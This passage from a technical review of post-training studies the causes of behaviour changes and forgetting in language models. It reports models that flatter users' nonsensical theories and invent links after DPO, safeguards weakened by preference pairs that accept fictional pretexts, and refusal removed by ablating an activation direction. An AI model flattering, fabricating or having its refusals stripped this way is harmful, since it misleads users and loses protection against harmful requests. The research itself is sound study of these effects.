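They then ran DPO and measured how the features in the model's responses had changed. Their predictions explained 90% of the variance in these changes. A second version, which made predictions for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Its prompt groups often made up only about 0.1% of the data each, so many probably had little effect on the model.

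The 90% is impressive, but the test was fairly easy because the prompts came from Dolci itself and the prediction and measurement used the same features. The result shows that DPO teaches a model to write more like the preferred responses, in detail and across many concepts, but it doesn't show that the method could predict a benchmark score or that any particular preference pair was responsible for a change.

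The more useful evidence is the method's correct prediction that DPO on Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards. In tests, four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests after DPO, and fewer harmless ones too. (The largest was trained on Tülu 3's preference data instead of Dolci.) Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the same work, describes examples in which the preferred response accepts a fictional pretext for a harmful request and the rejected one declines.

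Among the stranger discoveries, DPO made the model praise users for nonsensical physics theories, invent links when people asked about sensitive topics, and write enthusiastic stories in which characters' flatulence kills the fish in a pond. A developer would be unlikely to write a test for the last of these. Ai2 (2026), the institute that released Dolci, credits the discovery to public access to the individual responses.

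Bhalla and colleagues were less successful at removing these behaviours. For the safeguards, reward shaping, which adds a term for a chosen concept to the training objective, worked most consistently. It raised refusals of harmful requests without a matching rise in needless refusals. Filtering could only remove the examples that taught the unwanted behaviour, whereas reward shaping could train the model in the opposite direction.

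For the four behaviours tied to particular prompts, the best method they tried gave a statistically reliable reduction only for the invented links. When they filtered out one group of unwanted stories with a text search, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data, so DPO may have strengthened what the model had already learned.

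As a check, they planted a trait by rewriting 5% of the training examples to mention goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and several of their methods suppressed the trait. But a planted trait with its own vocabulary is easy to suppress, and removing individual words from training worked less well for broader traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence.

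### When removing examples does nothing

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee published *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned the mid-trained Olmo 3 7B model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its reasoning SFT data, using LoRA. They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during this training:

- using bold and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
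- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They ranked the examples for each behaviour with EK-FAC, a probe, a method based on Xiao and Aranguri's, and a language-model judge. Then they removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

For most behaviours, none of the rankings did better than removing the same number of examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the model from that run was a poor assistant and scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour too.

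Refusal was the exception. Filtering reduced it, and the probe and the judge worked best.

Rosser and Lee then trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, although bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker. Refusal did not increase, but it returned when they added the examples that the probe or judge had ranked in the top 25% for refusal. Removing those examples also weakens refusal, and the two results together are much stronger evidence that the examples cause it than either result alone.

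A failure to remove a behaviour could just mean that the rankings were bad. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and used each ranking to choose half of the mix to remove. The last column shows the share of answers to broader questions that were harmful after retraining.

| Ranking | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
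| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0.0% |

The judge and the probe can clearly find a harmful source in this control, but EK-FAC's 1.8-point advantage over random removal is within sampling error. Each figure is based on 800 answers, which gives the difference a standard error of about 1.7 points. The control is also much easier than the real task, because half of the data was harmful, all the harmful data came from one dataset, and the investigators could remove as many examples as that dataset contained. The methods could still miss a few hundred influential examples scattered through 25,000.

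Part of the explanation is that the behaviours may not have been new. The mid-trained model often failed to act as an assistant, giving a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after the short fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee therefore started its reasoning for it with the word "Okay", which moved it closer to the fine-tuned model on most behaviours and closed the whole gap on some. Sizeable gaps remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, and refusal did not increase at all.

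In a second prefilling test, they cut off responses from the released SFT model just before the behaviour appeared and had both models continue them. The mid-trained model continued them much as the SFT model did for most behaviours, but not for validating feelings or refusing.

Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned most of these behaviours as parts of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them all out together. This is plausible because Olmo 3's mid-training included instruction data. When they repeated some of the filtering from a checkpoint before mid-training, it worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, which supports their explanation. But it's still unclear why they couldn't filter out validating feelings when they started from the mid-trained model, since SFT seemed to have taught that behaviour. One reader proposed that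 the cues for a persona may be spread through the text in ways that no ranking can isolate.

The small scale of the training is a more serious limitation. The released SFT model gave usable answers 98% of the time, twice as often as the version that Rosser and Lee studied. Models that scored lower on the behaviours often scored lower as assistants too, so removing any data could weaken a behaviour just by leaving the model less well trained. LoRA on 1% of the data might also bring out behaviours the model already had, whereas full training would add new ones. The results are good evidence about light fine-tuning, but the full SFT run could have different effects.

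Another reader challenged the result on bold text. Rosser and Lee had removed the bold markers from training examples and found no reduction in the model's use of bold. The reader said they had done this only for coding examples, and that removing the markers from other examples did reduce it in a replication. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the base model's answers when using a chat template, compared with 29% in the original study. Much of the original rise from 29% to 96% may therefore have come from the prompt. The reader warned that the replication, which was quick and informal, might contain mistakes.

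Filtering pretraining data is a separate question, as other readers pointed out and Rosser and Lee accepted.

### How both sets of results can hold

The two groups mostly agree where their work overlaps. Xiao and Aranguri traced a change in refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably filter. In both cases the starting model clearly differed from the trained one. The OLMo 2 SFT checkpoint refused the requests that the DPO checkpoint accepted, and beginning the mid-trained Olmo 3 model's response with "Okay" did not make it refuse more.

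Redundancy probably explains much of the rest. Suppose any 2,000 of the 25,000 examples are enough to make the model behave as an assistant, and that behaving as an assistant brings out its habit of presenting both sides. Removing 25% of the examples leaves 18,750, so the habit remains no matter which ones are removed. But if only 1,500 examples teach the model to refuse, a good ranking can put nearly all of them in the top 2,500, and removing those 2,500 leaves too few to teach refusal. The narrow dataset in the bad-advice experiment was also redundant, since about 300 random examples did as much damage as all 5,900.

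Preference data may also be easier to trace than SFT data. An SFT example teaches everything about its response at once, including tone, layout and the fact that it answers the question. With a preference pair, subtracting the rejected response from the preferred one cancels much of what they share. Some of OLMo 2's pairs also encouraged refusal while others discouraged it, so removing 8% of them could change the net effect. Running the same method on the same behaviour at both stages would test this directly, but nobody has done so yet.

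Luo and colleagues ranked OLMo 2 7B's SFT examples by their influence on safety refusals, then changed 2.5% of the data in several ways. The table shows scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The score with unchanged data was 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Ranked most helpful to refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Give them double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
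| Rewrite the responses as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the responses to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the top-ranked examples had no more effect than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight moved the score in the wrong direction. But rewriting their responses to comply halved the score, a much larger drop than rewriting random examples produced. A developer could therefore change the model by rewriting the top-ranked examples, even though the model barely depended on their original responses. Rewriting them as refusals made the model worse on XSTest, where its score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

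A large effect from rewriting examples, or from swapping the labels on preference pairs, therefore shows how to change a behaviour but not what caused it. The failure of deletion here also qualifies the finding that refusal is filterable. Rosser and Lee removed 10 to 25% of their data, at least four times the share deleted here, and removing less might have had no effect.

All of these experiments trace behaviours such as refusing, flattering or using bold, and none traces a lost ability, such as worse translation, to particular examples. If the loss comes from many updates that each overwrite a little of what the model knew, it could be as spread out as the assistant habits in Olmo 3, and ranking the examples would help just as little. An investigator can check for this before ranking them by training the same starting model on an unrelated part of the data. If the change still appears,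 searching for the examples responsible is unlikely to be worth the effort.

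## Comparing weights and internal representations

Ablations require retraining, and so does any proper test of data attribution. An investigator who can't retrain can still learn something from two checkpoints, one from before a training stage and one from after. They can blend the weights and test the blends, or compare what the two networks compute on the same text.

### Interpolating between two checkpoints

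Interpolation mixes the weights of two checkpoints in a chosen proportion:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

The blend is the later model at $\alpha = 0$ and the earlier one at $\alpha = 1$. Suppose a model translates 70% of sentences correctly before a stage and 60% after it. If the halfway blend gets 66%, a developer can partly reverse the change in the weights and recover some of the lost accuracy. If the halfway blend gets 10%, the weights between the two checkpoints don't work, even though both checkpoints do.

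*BUMP* (2026) gives the usual measure of such a collapse, the loss barrier:

$$B = \max_{\alpha \in [0,1]} L(\theta(\alpha)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[L(\theta_{\text{pre}}) + L(\theta_{\text{post}})\right]$$

where $L$ is the loss. A barrier near zero suggests that the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights that all work well. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to leave the basin, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

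*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found no loss barrier between the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. But the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats on the path to the base model from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B or Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had much more pretraining on code or mathematics. An increase that large makes the right token at least 800 times less likely on average. This is a little odd because the path ends at a base model that works well, so a mismatch in the models' settings may have contributed.

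The choice of test can also produce a collapse. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a sharp barrier on the path to a DPO model, measured by the loss on a boxed answer placed directly after the question. That model normally writes thousands of characters of reasoning before answering, so it would do badly on this test anyway.

Neither result shows whether the later model still has the ability. Both checkpoints may have it despite a collapse, and a smooth recovery may occur because the earlier model's weights bring the ability back.

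### Different curves for different costs

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, interpolated between base and instruct models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They mostly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc, but linear interpolation gave similar results. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B. ToxiGen tests for toxicity, and higher scores are safer.

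| Share of base weights ($\alpha$) | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH, hardest problems | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (instruct) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |
| 0.1 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 44.1 | 0.173 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 43.2 |
| 1 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |

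Post-training lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 2.5 points. Blending in 10% of the base weights recovers 1.6 of those points, and an equal blend scores higher than either the base or the post-trained model. Calibration error falls more evenly, by about a fifth with the first 10% and about half with the equal blend. Instruction following barely declines at 10% but is much worse at 30%.

On ToxiGen, mixing in the first 10% of base weights removes about two-thirds of the gain from post-training, and all of it in Qwen2.5-7B. Hu and colleagues write that no blend is less safe than the base model, but the Qwen blends score up to 2.5 points below it. Gemma's score is almost exactly 43.2 for the base model and for every blend with at least half base weights. This looks more like the model giving the same answer to every question than a measure of its safety, so part of the drop may be a change in how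 the model answers.

These curves suggest that a developer can't undo every decline in performance with one setting. They are only weak evidence that the declines have different causes, since a single change in the weights could affect one test gradually and push another past a threshold. The shapes also vary between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 30% share of base weights was enough to cut the calibration error on GPQA from 0.320 to 0.065. Results for the smaller Gemma models fluctuated more as the proportion changed.

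The weights can't be moved far past the instruct model without hurting performance. When Hu and colleagues doubled the weight change that post-training had made, IFEval fell to 10.3 and MATH to 0.6.

### Averaging to reduce the alignment tax

Researchers first used this kind of averaging to reduce the alignment tax, not to explain it. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then applied a simple form of RLHF that sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

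They compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, LoRA and several other remedies. At most levels of reward, the averaged models kept more of their old abilities than the others did. Averaging also beat mixing in pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even when the mix contained four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data. They recommend giving the RLHF model a weight of 0.2, or $\alpha = 0.8$ in the notation above.

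Averaging only some layers gives a rough idea of where in the network the trade-off arises. When Lin and colleagues averaged just the lowest third, both the reward and the old abilities improved. They then chose a separate averaging proportion for each third. On Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO model built on Mistral-7B, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the chat win rate slightly.

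Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tax remained. Their "before" model had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiments cover only what RLHF added. Finding that the lowest layers matter also doesn't show which data or objective changed them.

### When merging fails

Harmon tried the same remedy on three 7-billion-parameter models, and it worked for only one. The results below compare each merged model with the post-trained model used to make it, after correcting for guessing.

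- **OpenThinker-7B, merged with Qwen2.5 Instruct.** The merges forgot 7 to 9% of questions and gained 11 to 12%, a small improvement overall.
- **Qwen2.5-Coder, merged with its base model.** Even a small share of the base model made performance worse.
- **OpenThinker3-7B, merged with Qwen2.5 Instruct.** The merges forgot 28 to 33% of questions and gained 2 to 4%. They often repeated words or phrases and never gave an answer.

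The OpenThinker3 merges were also far worse than Qwen2.5 Instruct, so performance collapsed between two working models. Someone who tested only the merges might conclude that OpenThinker3's training had destroyed a lot of knowledge, but OpenThinker3 itself had forgotten only about 8%.

Harmon suggests that the merges may have failed because each used only two checkpoints, while earlier work often used eight or more, or because the weights had moved further apart than is usual in studies of merging. The first explanation seems weaker, because Lin and colleagues and Hu and colleagues also merged two checkpoints at a time, as did SmolLM3's developers in their last step. The loss barrier for the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder fits the second explanation. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) also found that the barrier between fine-tuned models grows with training time, though under LoRA it stayed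 moderate even for heavily overfitted models. Nobody has yet measured how far apart the weights moved in Harmon's models and shown that this predicts which merges fail.

### Where a model stores facts

Comparing activations can show more directly what a stage changed. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B with their instruct versions and with models that had been through SFT alone. To find where each model stores facts, they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

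1. The model reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the investigator saves its activations at every layer and token.
2. The model reads a false statement that differs only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. The model reads the false statement again, but the investigator replaces the activations at one layer and token with those saved from the true one.

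Each prompt asks whether the statement is true. The effect of the replacement is

$$M = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

If $M$ is high, the replaced activations carried information about the fact. Repeating the third step for every layer and token maps where the model uses that information.

The maps hardly changed. Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between the Llama base model's map and each post-trained model's map was between 0.98 and 0.998. Mistral's correlations were at least 0.97, except in one case where the SFT model called most false statements true and the method couldn't work. The result also held for facts taken from the SFT data.

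Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero. Two maps therefore agree wherever both are zero, which makes high correlations easier to get. The Llama maps still differed by up to 0.5 at individual points, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Du and colleagues also moved activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

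These findings are evidence against the idea that post-training broadly erases or relocates factual knowledge, but they don't show that the model can still use that knowledge. Harmon compared the same Llama base and instruct models and found that the instruct model had forgotten the answers to 21% of the questions in a group of knowledge tests. The two studies used very different questions, and Du and colleagues chose simple, unambiguous facts. It would be more informative to trace only the facts that a model got right before post-training and wrong after it.

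### Truthfulness, refusal and confidence

Du and colleagues also used probes to find the direction in each model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. The directions in the base and post-trained models were very similar. For Llama, a classifier built from the base model's activations was about as accurate on the instruct model as one built from the instruct model's own activations, with differences of −2 to +4 points. Adding the base model's direction to the instruct model's activations flipped its answers about as well as adding the instruct model's own direction.

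Activations also provide evidence about capability. If a model gets a fact wrong after post-training but its activations still separate the true statement from the false one, the problem is probably in how it uses that information to produce an answer.

For refusal, however, the base model's direction was quite unlike those of the post-trained models. Du and colleagues found each model's direction by comparing its activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then removed a direction while the models processed harmful requests, or added it while the models processed harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

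| Model and change | Unchanged | Its own direction | SFT model's direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, removed on harmful requests | 99 | 79 | – | 99 |
| SFT, added on harmless requests | 1 | 100 | – | 85 |
| Instruct, removed on harmful requests | 98 | 1 | 36 | 95 |
| Instruct, added on harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 98 | 8 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction transfers poorly. That is clearly true of the instruct model, but adding the direction to the SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing the SFT model's own refusal direction left most of its refusals in place, so a single direction doesn't explain all of its refusal behaviour.

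The table can't show how refusal develops from one stage to the next, because the SFT model is Tülu 3's and the instruct model is Meta's. They share a base model, but neither was trained from the other.

This is relevant to over-refusal because it suggests that post-training creates much of the mechanism for refusing. But the unchanged models refused almost none of the harmless prompts, so the experiment doesn't explain why a model would refuse one.

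The direction also doesn't show which data produced it, since safety examples, preference pairs or a change in tone could all have moved the activations the same way.

To study calibration, Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which make a model more or less confident while hardly affecting which token it ranks first. They picked ten neurons in the last layer of each model that had large output weights and affected all tokens about equally. The selected neurons were mostly the same before and after post-training and had similar weights, so they conclude that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

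That conclusion may be too strong. The comparison covers only the neurons' weights, and a neuron with unchanged weights could still have a larger effect if earlier layers activate it more. Measuring the activations, or switching the neurons off in both models, would be a better test.

### How training affects what interpretability can find

The result of even a well-run internal comparison may depend on how the model was trained. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. They trained these from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven methods. The behaviours were treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations.

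They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to detect the quirks from the models' activations on text unrelated to the quirks. One technique was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it led to the right quirk 41% of the time. It did so only 11% of the time when the quirk came from edits to OLMo's own DPO data, which is closer to how a side effect would arise in practice.

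No training method was consistently easiest to interpret, and the ranking changed with the quirk, the technique and the base model. The source of the training data also mattered, as synthetic examples made the submarine quirk harder to find. Changing the order of the data made little difference in the one family tested.

If an investigator finds a large internal change after SFT and a faint one after DPO, SFT may have done more, or its effects may just be easier to see. Failing to find any change is even weaker evidence. Access to an earlier checkpoint helps, since Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing each model with a reference.

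Their models were small and the quirks harmless, and they didn't test causal tracing or refusal directions. So it isn't clear how far the warning applies to the findings on Llama and Mistral. Repeating those comparisons on models trained from one base model with different recipes would be a good way to find out.

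## What makes models lose abilities

Comparing two networks can show that training changed them, but explaining why a model lost an ability takes controlled training experiments. Researchers have mainly used these to test three possible causes:

- **The training algorithm.** SFT may do more damage than reinforcement learning.
- **The source of the responses.** SFT usually teaches a model to copy someone else's responses, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own.
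- **The distance moved.** Any training may do damage if it takes the model far enough from its starting point.

In most recipes these causes occur together, because SFT trains on responses the model didn't write and changes the model a lot. Separating their effects requires changing one cause while holding the others fixed.

### What each objective rewards

SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\beta}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

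where $\pi_\beta$ is whoever wrote the example responses. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here the responses come from the model in training, $\pi$, so the data is on-policy. The advantage $A$ is positive for responses that score higher than the model's other responses to the same prompt and negative for those that score lower.

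The two objectives also correspond to different directions of KL divergence from a target distribution $\pi^*$:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad\quad \text{reverse: } \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

SFT minimises the forward divergence between the model and its target, which is the source of the examples. This divergence is large if the model gives a low probability to responses that are common in the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, which is large if the model often produces responses that are rare in the target. Here the target is the starting model with high-reward responses made more likely.

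Suppose a model works out 12 × 15 correctly in 50% of attempts by splitting the 15 into 10 and 5, correctly in 10% by long multiplication, and gets the answer wrong in the other 40%. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answers and keep the two methods in the same proportion, 83% to 17%. SFT on examples that all use long multiplication pushes the model towards using that method every time. Both models would always be right, but the divergence from the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, would be 0.5 nats after reinforcement learning and 2.3 nats after SFT.

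*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the model closest to the starting model among those that always answer correctly. The proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

The direction of the KL divergence doesn't by itself determine which training method forgets more. Reverse KL has a reputation for concentrating on a few kinds of response, which suggests that reinforcement learning should forget more. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) simulated both directions with simple bell curves. When the model was a single curve, reverse KL forgot slightly more. When the model had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, forward KL lost some of the old peak, while reverse KL kept nearly all of it. But reverse KL also forgot when the new task was far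 from anything the model already did.

Forgetting also depends on the training target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows theoretically that SFT on new data alone eventually leaves no probability on the old behaviour, while mixing in a share $\lambda$ of old examples keeps a share $\lambda$ of the probability on it. Reinforcement learning avoids this loss, but its target in the analysis includes the old behaviour from the start. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes the general point that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as the objectives.

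### Evidence for distance

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning (GRPO) and no KL penalty. They compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six benchmarks of existing abilities, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their old scores, while the SFT models lost much more. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with sharp drops on the six benchmarks.

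This comparison changes the algorithm and the source of the responses together, because the SFT responses for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that neither is the underlying cause. They found that forgetting followed the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

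A quadratic function of this quantity explained 71% of the variance in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy task. In the toy task, measures of weight change explained 34 to 58% of the variance, and measures of activation change explained 52 to 55%.

They also used the toy task to separate the effect of distance from that of the training algorithm. They trained a three-layer network to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit was a correct label for an even image. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothing it lost. Ordinary SFT used arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even image and 1 for every odd one.

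For comparison, they built an oracle set of labels, the closest to the starting network's own outputs among labellings that are always right. If the network gave an image a 40% chance of being a 4, 20% of being an 8 and 40% of being odd, the oracle would label it 4 two-thirds of the time and 8 one-third. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network already trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as that network.

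In this task, SFT does little harm if its labels are close to what the network would already have output, even if they aren't on-policy. This is good evidence that distance from the network's original outputs matters more than the training algorithm, but it comes only from a very small network.

### Evidence for on-policy data

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. For SFT, they used correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the other tasks, in points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is a simpler policy-gradient method than GRPO and doesn't use its advantage estimate.

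| Model | Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

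The other tasks include two safety tests, so the drops don't reflect only lost capability. GRPO's results on Countdown are still striking, since the Llama model gained 60 points there and lost nothing on the other tasks. REINFORCE provides weaker evidence because models trained with it often learned much less, and we'd expect a model that learns little to forget less.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. The most informative test kept the SFT objective and varied only when the model generated its training responses. When it generated new responses at the start of each epoch, it matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. It forgot badly if it generated them all before training.

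That last result is hard to reconcile with the oracle experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only a model's correct responses amounts to sampling from the always-correct model closest to it. SFT on those responses should therefore cause very little forgetting, yet Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training this way on MMLU, more than the 28.9 it lost with the larger model's responses. The likely reason is that each prompt had at most five responses and the model trained on them twice, so it learned those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. This fits its final KL divergence from the starting model, which was nearly ten times that of the GRPO model. Labels close to the starting model may be enough to limit forgetting with the oracle experiment's ten possible outputs, but not with paragraph-long responses.

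Chen and colleagues also checked how well KL divergence predicted forgetting in their smaller models, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.52, so the comparable $R^2$ is only 0.27. The correlation is weak partly because they pooled tasks with very different scales. The divergence was in the hundreds for SFT on Countdown but below 10 for Qwen on MMLU.

For every pairing of model and task, GRPO had the smallest KL divergence and the smallest drop. Of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two of six cases. KL divergence therefore separates reinforcement learning from SFT well, but doesn't reliably predict which of two SFT runs will cause more forgetting.

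### A rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on seven tasks in sequence. With SFT, its final scores on those tasks averaged 10.4 points below their peaks, compared with 2.3 points below with GRPO. Its MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5 to 30.6 after SFT but rose slightly after GRPO. Some of this gap may come from the learning rate, which was ten times higher for SFT.

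They too found that the KL penalty was not the main reason, although training without it was unstable and needed several restarts. Their explanation is that GRPO does not update the model on questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, while SFT pushes it towards the reference answer every time.

Shenfeld and colleagues read this as a claim that reinforcement learning benefits from negative examples, and compared four objectives on the chemistry task:

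| | Learns from wrong answers | Ignores wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | GRPO | REINFORCE with weight 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones |
| Outside responses | SimPO | SFT |

Both on-policy methods forgot little, and SimPO behaved like SFT. This is good evidence that negative examples aren't the reason, but it doesn't fully answer Lai and colleagues, because on-policy methods share much of the property they consider important. The REINFORCE variant makes no update when every answer is wrong, and its updates cancel out on average when every answer is right.

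Two other results count against their explanation more directly. Chen and colleagues trained a model on its own correct responses, which leaves out the questions it always gets wrong, and the model still forgot badly. When Lai and colleagues ran GRPO without the questions the model couldn't answer, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If those questions hardly affected the model, removing them should have changed little, though some would have become answerable during training. Lai and colleagues describe their explanation as empirically motivated, not proven. A cleaner test would be to run SFT without the questions the model already answers reliably.

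### Counterexamples from 2026

Later experiments show that on-policy data isn't enough to prevent forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) compared GRPO with self-distillation, which trains a model to match the token probabilities of a copy that sees extra feedback. Both methods train on the model's own responses. After training on mathematics, the self-distilled model scored 56.4 on AIME problems, compared with 44.7 for the GRPO model. But after further training on science, tool use and coding, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4, and its tool-use score, which was 48.9 before any training, had fallen to 9.9. The GRPO model finished above the original model in every category. Self-distillation also changed the weights and responses more than GRPO did, which fits the distance account.

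More on-policy data doesn't always mean less forgetting. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026), training Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry lowered its average score on six other tests by 6.6 points with SFT and 4.5 with on-policy training. Training on a mixture of the model's own tokens and a teacher's lowered it by only 1.4 points and taught the most chemistry.

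Reinforcement learning can also cause a lot of forgetting when the tasks are unfamiliar. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent image-reasoning tasks in sequence. The model's average score on eleven general tests fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with SFT.

They argue that KL divergence on the new task is the wrong distance, because forgetting happens on old tasks. They prove that the change in expected reward on an old task is at most

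$$B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{old}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum response length in tokens, and $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{old}}$ the average divergence per token on old-task prompts. A model can stay close to its starting point on the new task and still drift on the old one, as InstructGPT may have done under its strong KL penalty.

Luo and colleagues tested the idea by penalising changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. The model's final average on the five tasks was 67.3, against 55.9 for the best ordinary method, and its divergence on old tasks was much lower. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave an average of only 56.2. This is some of the best evidence for the distance account, provided that distance is measured on the abilities at risk.

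Direct tests of KL divergence on the new task give mixed results:

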